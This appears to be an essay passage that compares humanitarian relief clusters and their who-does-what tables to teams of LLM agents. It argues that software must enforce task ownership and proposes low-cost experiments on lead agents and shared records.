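A record of who is doing what is often sufficient if the tasks are separate, the list is complete, the agents are willing to do all of them, and the software enforces the record. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* argues that role names do not make a team dependable, and that the software has to enforce ownership and restrict who can change what. Clusters could never enforce ownership with a 3W table, because any charity could ignore it and drive to the same village as another.

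A team needs more than a record if nobody has worked out how to divide the job, or if agents keep leaving the same tasks undone. Somebody then has to look for missing work, divide it up and assign it. That could be a lead agent, a dedicated planner or the person running the project.

This question is much easier to test with AI agents than it was with clusters. An experiment could compare teams that have a lead, a record, both or neither, which the evaluations of relief work could not do. Agachan and colleagues ran 86 trials in about six hours for $47.71. At that price, the 1,800 trials needed to detect a fall in missed tasks from 20% to 15% would cost around $1,000 and take about five days. Harder tasks would cost far more, but the experiment would not require withholding help from any district.
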